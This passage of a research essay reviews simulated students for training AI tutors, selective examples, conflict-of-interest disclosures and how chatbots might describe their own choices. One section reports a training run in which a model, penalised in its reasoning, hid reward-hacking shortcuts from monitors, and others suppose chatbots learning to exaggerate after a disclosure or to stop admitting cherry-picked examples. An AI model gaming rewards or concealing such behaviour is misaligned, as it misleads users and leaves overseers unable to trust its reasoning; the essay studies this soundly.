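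The StudentSim tutor's advantage is larger, but the simulated student may not be the reason. The tutor's reward included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a bonus for teaching through questions, and the raters judged almost the same two things. The GPT-5.4 reward had neither. Yang and colleagues count these additions as a benefit of their simulator because the additions work by reading the simulator's internal state, and GPT-5.4 doesn't expose its own. But ordinary software can check many statements about a chessboard. Adding such a check to both rewards would show how much the choice of student matters. It would also help to measure whether anyone plays better after reading the advice, which this study didn't do.

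### PEARL

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics tutor and checked their simulator in more ways. The simulator breaks each problem into pieces of knowledge, records which ones the student has mastered, and updates the record during the conversation. Each simulated student also has five traits, including perseverance and attention. The simulator first decides what the student will do, such as ask for help or wander off the subject, and then writes the student's reply.

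PEARL's reward doesn't come from a test. A judge model reads the whole conversation and scores the tutor on eight qualities:

- accuracy
- not giving away the answer
- completeness
- keeping the mental load manageable
- guiding through questions
- getting students to reflect on their own thinking
- adapting to the student
- emotional support

An unfinished lesson scores zero on every quality. Training compares conversations on each quality separately before averaging the results, so that no single quality dominates. Lessons grew to 15 rounds without a penalty for length, and adding one reduced them to about seven.

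Chang and colleagues tested the simulator and the judge separately. Experts shown a mix of real and simulated replies identified them correctly 61.8 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The figures for two older simulators were 63.3 and 65.3 percent, so the improvement was small. The new simulator also produced all 13 kinds of student behaviour the researchers looked for, compared with 11 for each of the others, and simulated students with higher ability settings gave more correct answers. The judge agreed with experienced teachers about which of two lessons was better in 82 percent of 300 pairs, but in only 69 percent of pairs where the lessons were close in quality.

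The trained tutor scored 13.3 points higher than the untrained model with PEARL's own simulator, and 11.0 and 14.9 points higher with the two older ones, so it had not just learned the quirks of a single simulated student. But those scores seem to come from the same judge that supplied the reward, so a tutor that had learned the judge's quirks would do well with all three simulators. This is less of a worry because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in the reward, also scored the trained tutor higher, by 15.1 points, and teachers who didn't know which tutor was which preferred the trained one in 64 percent of comparisons and the untrained one in 31 percent. The lessons probably improved, but no real students took them.

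### What happens with real students

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested a tutoring system on simulated students and then on real ones. Their software chooses among 20 sets of tutoring instructions according to the school subject. With simulated students, its lessons scored 0.694 on a scale based on GPT-5-mini's judgments, compared with 0.647 for the instructions a Dutch tutoring company was already using. In 656 conversations with 359 Dutch high-school students, the software scored 0.565 and the company's instructions 0.569, so the advantage disappeared.

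The live version had less training on simulated students and kept learning from real ones, so it did not test the simulator alone. In simulation, the software had come to favour asking students to explain the topic to the tutor, but with real students it switched to warm, step-by-step coaching. Perhaps this is because simulated students are language models, which write explanations more readily than teenagers do.

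Ross and Andreas (2024), in *Toward In-Context Teaching*, found a similar gap. Their program ATOM works out a student's misconception and picks the example that should do most to correct it. It taught simulated students much more efficiently than GPT-4. When people were learning a made-up numerical function, both did better than random examples, but neither was clearly better than the other. GPT-4 tended to begin with small numbers, which Ross and Andreas suggest are easier for people to learn from. The simulated students found all numbers equally easy, so starting with small ones gave GPT-4 no advantage with them.

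Training on simulated learners can carry over to people, as it did for Band and colleagues. But in Shu and colleagues' experiment, hints trained on simulated decisions led to fewer correct answers than hints trained on human decisions.

Trials with real students can measure learning directly. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi studied 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Pupils tutored with LearnLM's help solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for those with only human tutors. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that personalising lessons by reinforcement learning raised exam scores by 0.145 standard deviations. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training on simulated students, but researchers could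 use the same outcomes to test it.

### What the student assumes about the examples

A simulated student can make realistic mistakes in chess or algebra and still have unrealistic beliefs about why a tutor chose an example. These beliefs can change which tutor earns the higher reward.

Suppose that weight loss on a diet is spread evenly between 0 and 12 kilograms. The student knows that the spread is even and starts at zero, but doesn't know the maximum. A tutor shows the student three dieters, and on the test the student must give the most that anyone loses.

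A student who thinks the dieters were drawn at random should guess a maximum one-third higher than the largest figure shown, because the largest of three random draws falls, on average, three-quarters of the way to the maximum. If the student instead thinks a helpful tutor chose the dieters as a lesson, they expect the examples to include the top of the range and take the largest figure as the maximum.

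| Dieters shown | Guess if the student assumes a random draw | Guess if the student assumes a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to cover the range: 4, 8 and 12 kg | 16 kg | 12 kg (correct) |
| A typical random draw: 3, 6 and 9 kg | 12 kg (correct) | 9 kg |

Random draws vary, so the tutors should be compared by average squared error. The student who assumes a random draw has an error of 16 with the tutor who covers the range and 9.6 with the tutor who draws at random. The student who assumes a lesson has errors of 0 and 14.4, respectively. Training with each student would therefore reward a different tutor. If developers train with the student who assumes a lesson, the tutor will learn to show 4, 8 and 12 kilograms, and people who take these for a random draw will expect a maximum of 16 kilograms.

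Training with a mixture of simulated students solves this only if the mixture matches the public. If a share p of students assume a random draw, a tutor that covers the range has an average error of 16p, and a tutor that draws at random has an average error of 9.6p + 14.4(1 − p). Covering the range is better when p is below about 69 percent, so a developer who assumes 50 percent when the true share is 80 percent will train a tutor to cover the range when drawing at random would produce less error.

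The same mismatch can hide a seriously misleading selection. Suppose a diet works for 20 percent of people, but learners start out thinking that 20 and 80 percent are equally likely. The tutor shows them five success stories. People who take these for a random sample become 99.9 percent sure that the diet works for 80 percent. A simulated student who assumes that the tutor picked the stories to show how people manage the diet stays at 50 percent, so the reward does not reflect the harm to real people. If the test also covers meal planning and the stories help with that, training will reward the tutor for showing them.

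A prompted language model might easily discount the stories correctly when real readers don't, which would be another way for a simulated student to know too much. It has read a great deal about cherry-picking, and it can do the arithmetic that many people in the experiments described earlier failed to do.

Nobody seems to have tested a published simulator for this. Ross and Andreas at least state what their simulated students assume:

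P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × P(y₁ | x₁, h) × P(y₂ | x₂, h) × …

Here h is a possible rule, each x is a question the teacher chose, and each y is its correct answer. The formula has no term for the chance that the teacher would choose x, so the simulated students learn from the answers but not from the choice of questions. Ross and Andreas mention that real students may reason about why a teacher chose an example, and leave this to future work. The checks on StudentSim and PEARL would not reveal a wrong sampling assumption either, because they concern chess moves, corrections and mathematics problems, where the right answer is the same however the tutor chose its hints.

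### A test for simulated students

Researchers could show the same examples to people and to simulated students under four conditions. One group would read that the examples were drawn at random, a second that a tutor chose them to cover the range, and a third that a seller picked the best results. The fourth would get no explanation, which matters most because chatbots seldom give one.

The simulator should match people in how much each explanation changes their answers, what they assume without one, and how much individuals differ. Suppose people who see examples of 4, 8 and 12 kilograms without an explanation guess 15 on average, as they would if three-quarters of them assumed the examples were drawn at random and the rest assumed they were chosen to teach. A simulator that averages 12.5 has the wrong mix of assumptions, even if its replies sound human. The examples should be new, because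 a language model's training data may include the published experiments, and researchers should hold some out when fitting the simulator.

The researchers could then train one tutor with the original simulator and another with the corrected one, and have people learn from both. If people do better with the tutor that scores higher on the corrected simulator, that simulator is a reasonable guide for choosing between the two. It could still fail later, because training favors displays that score highly, and these may be unlike any in the test. Developers would need to repeat the human test with examples that the finished tutor selects.

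## When does a disclosure itself mislead?

A truthful notice can make readers' beliefs less accurate if the adviser slants the advice further to compensate, or if readers put too much trust in anything without a notice. A notice can also mislead if it leaves out something important, or if its writer didn't know how the information was really selected.

### Advisers who disclose and then exaggerate

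Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. An experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, shows how disclosure can backfire. In it, 147 students either estimated the value of coins in jars or advised the estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high.

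The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested an average of $16.48, and those secretly paid for high guesses suggested $20.16. When a bold line under the advice disclosed that the adviser earned more from high guesses, the average suggestion rose to $24.16. Estimators' average error also rose, from $5.14 without the disclosure to $6.69 with it.

This result is harder to interpret because people tended to underestimate the value of the coins, so exaggerated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, reports a second experiment that avoids this problem. The 261 participants either estimated the sale prices of four houses or gave advice on them, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers with a conflict of interest had to write out the disclosure by hand.

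| Advisers paid for high estimates | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration above the adviser's own estimate | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Amount estimators took off the advice | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Exaggeration that remained | about $20,100 | about $26,000 |
| Estimators' earnings per house | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Estimators removed about half of the exaggeration when the conflict was disclosed, compared with 36 percent when it wasn't. But the exaggeration had grown so much that they needed to remove about 61 percent to be no worse off. Their final estimates were not significantly higher than without disclosure, but they earned significantly less.

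Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examine two reasons why advisers react this way. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the audience to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned.

Readers may also fail to use a disclosure even when the adviser doesn't react to it. Cain's dissertation describes a study in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make their answers too high or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source "may have been trying" to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the wording of the notice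 made no significant difference, though a study this size could have missed a modest effect.

### When does disclosure help?

Cain expects disclosure to help people who know how much to discount advice, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers. Patients and home buyers rarely know this. Competition may also restrain advisers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used another coin-jar experiment to study advisers with reputations to protect. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

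Cain and Banker (2020) report in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that laboratory results on disclosure conflict. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor's bias is harder to discount because the doctor may not be aware of it.

Chatbots can resemble either case. If a company has instructed a chatbot to persuade, a notice can quote the instruction, as the intent disclosure did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. That gives readers the kind of clarity that Cain and Banker consider unrealistic for doctors. If the bias comes from training that nobody designed to mislead, the notice has no such instruction to quote.

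### Could a chatbot adapt to its own disclosure?

The intent-disclosure experiment measured only how readers responded, because its chatbot had no information about who had seen the notice. A company that used such a notice for months could keep adjusting its chatbot, which might reduce the notice's benefit.

A model could learn strategic exaggeration without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose a company trains a sales chatbot on conversations with people who have seen a disclosure, and rewards it for each sale. Training will favour whatever persuades those people, which may include stronger claims or more one-sided examples. The company could produce the same result by trying out different instructions for the chatbot and keeping those that sell most.

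A model trained not to mislead people might treat "the user has seen a disclosure" as permission to be one-sided, though moral licensing is more speculative for a machine. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same records and sales instructions in every conversation, and telling it in half of them that the user has seen a notice. If it picks more success stories in that half, it is adapting to the notice. A second test should continue the training with the notice in place, because a model that doesn't adapt at first may learn to.

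### What a missing label implies

Labels on some items can change what people believe about the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Implied Truth Effect* by showing 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

The warning label lowered the average accuracy rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a label, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. When asked, 21.5 percent of participants who saw the warnings said that fact-checkers had checked and verified the unlabelled headlines.

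These effects are small, and the labels still lowered average belief in false headlines. If the effects stayed the same size, labelling fewer than about a fifth of false headlines would have raised average belief in them. The implied truth effect should shrink as labels become rarer, but only if readers realise how few headlines anyone has checked.

Giving unlabelled items more credit can be perfectly rational. If a share p of headlines are true, and accurate fact-checkers examine a share c of all headlines and label only the false ones, then

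P(true | no label) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, half the headlines were true and participants learned that fact-checkers had examined 75 percent of them. The formula gives an unlabelled headline an 80 percent chance of being true, up from 50 percent before the labels, which matches the 16 true headlines among the 20 unlabelled ones. Readers who reason this way are more accurate on average, but they also give more credit to the four unlabelled headlines that were false. People's willingness to share these false headlines rose from 29.8 to 36.2 percent.

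The danger is greater when readers overestimate how much anyone has checked. If only 5 percent of headlines have been checked, an unlabelled one has a 51 percent chance of being true, but a reader who assumes 75 percent have been checked will put that chance at 80 percent. An AI company could cause the same mistake by adding "These examples are hand-picked" only when an automatic check catches a one-sided selection. Users may then assume that every other answer shows typical cases.

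Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. They showed a third group "TRUE" stamps on verified headlines as well as "FALSE" stamps on disputed ones, so a headline with neither was clearly unchecked. The implied truth effect disappeared and reversed slightly. A chatbot could similarly use separate labels for random samples, hand-picked examples and answers whose selection nobody has checked.

### Silence about bad results

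One argument from economic theory is that readers might not need labels at all. Milgrom developed it in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Grossman made a similar argument about product quality the same year. Suppose five companies sell diets that work for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of people. Each company knows its own rate and can publish it or stay silent, but can't lie.

If every company stayed silent, readers would expect each to have the average rate of 50 percent, so the companies with rates of 70 and 90 percent would do better by publishing. Readers would then expect a silent company to have the average of the three lowest rates, 30 percent, so the company with 50 percent would publish too. The two remaining companies average 20 percent, so the one with 30 percent would also publish. Only the worst company gains nothing by publishing, so readers can work out its rate from its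 silence.

The argument fails if readers aren't suspicious enough. If they still expect 50 percent from any silent company, the two worst companies can hide their results, and readers will overestimate them by 40 and 20 points. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found this kind of failure in a simple game where senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and those who expected more trust had more reason to withhold information.

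Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what an answer left out. They also can't tell whether a chatbot withheld a success rate or never found one, whereas in the theory everyone knows the company has the figure. A VoxEU column on the same research concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A chatbot could do this by always including a line that reads either "Success rate: 20 in 100" or "Success rate: we searched and found none".

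### True facts chosen to mislead

A notice can mislead by what it leaves out, even if every statement in it is true. "Software chose these five stories from 400 records" sounds like a random draw, but it would also be true if the software had picked only successes.

People often mislead with true statements when they have something to hide. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, gave 96 students situations in which the truth was awkward. In one, a man had won $2,000 at poker but lost $4,500 on other games, and his wife asked whether he had gambled. He could mislead her without lying by answering, "I won $2000 playing Poker". Across all the situations, students chose the full truth 37 percent of the time, a misleading truth just as often, and an outright lie only 10 percent of the time.

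Shafto and colleagues' formula for a helpful teacher can describe this behaviour if the exponent α is negative. Suppose a speaker can state either of two true facts, one that would leave the listener 80 percent sure of the truth and one that would leave them 20 percent sure. A helpful speaker with α = 1 states the more revealing fact 80 percent of the time. This falls to 20 percent with α = −1 and about 6 percent with α = −2.

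Ransom and colleagues also ran a game in which people chose clues about a treasure map. The clues had to be true, but some pointed towards the wrong map. Players trying to hide the right map chose misleading clues far more often when the other player expected a helpful teammate rather than an opponent.

*What Lies Behind the Data?* (Ransom, 2019) tested 98 adults on the receiving side of the game. Those who believed that a misleading clue came from a teammate usually chose the wrong map it pointed to. Those told that it came from an opponent chose that map over the right one only about a fifth of the time. But suspicious players seemed to pick at random among the maps that the clue hadn't ruled out, rather than work out which one was right.

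A reassuring notice may do more harm than no notice, because it can lead readers to trust information selected by someone working against them as if it came from someone on their side. Even knowing the selection rule accurately does not fully protect readers, since some informed users in Chandra and colleagues' simulation still became sure of something false.

### When the model describes its own choices

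A chatbot that writes its own notice may get it wrong without intending to deceive. Jang and colleagues found that language models are bad at random sampling, so a model that writes "I picked these cases at random" is probably wrong. The model may also leave out that the user's wording narrowed its search.

Training can make a model's account of itself less complete. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

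Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms connected with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If these measures describe the same shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

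In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change. The run was small, was not part of any production model, and concerned shortcuts in tasks, not the choice of examples. But a similar problem could arise if a developer penalised a chatbot whenever it admitted to picking favourable stories, because the easiest way to avoid the penalty might be to stop admitting it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi quotes Google's general policy of not training models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning.

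A company can also choose what to disclose about itself. Thezvi complains that Google's report compares Argon with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead, most clearly in the sycophancy results. If that is right, the report would flatter Argon even if each comparison were accurate.

### Notices generated from search logs

When a system retrieves records, ordinary software can log each search and fill in the notice from the log, so the notice doesn't have to rely on the model's description of its own behavior.

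| | Notice written by the model | Notice generated from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "I chose a range of typical experiences." | "Searched 400 records for 'success', found 60 and showed the first five." |
| Where it comes from | The model's description of its own choices | The recorded search terms, results and cases shown |
| How to check it | Compare it with a log, if there is one | Repeat the search on a saved copy of the records |
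| Main weakness | It can sound plausible and be false | It records what the system did, but not why |

The log would show that the model searched for "success", even if the model never mentioned it. It would not show why the model chose that word, or whether it described the successes more warmly than the failures. The log also can't cover examples the model recalled from its training. Readers can learn from the notice only that those examples did not come from a search, which is close to the vague warnings that failed in the urn experiment.

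Someone also has to make sure the company doesn't alter the log. The system could send an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of each entry as it is made, so the auditor could detect any later change. The auditor would also need the chatbot's instructions, because a log of searches doesn't show that a sponsor asked for favourable results.

Auditors can check some claims without trusting the log. Suppose a chatbot claims to pick dieters at random from records in which 20 percent succeeded. An auditor asks it for five stories 40 separate times and gets 60 successes among the 200 stories. Random draws would produce about 40 successes, and fewer than one in a thousand such audits would produce 60 or more. The auditor can therefore reject the claim without knowing whether the cause was the model, its instructions or a software fault. The auditor should ask in the ways real users do, including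 "How has this diet changed people's lives?", because a chatbot may sample fairly only when the question is neutral.
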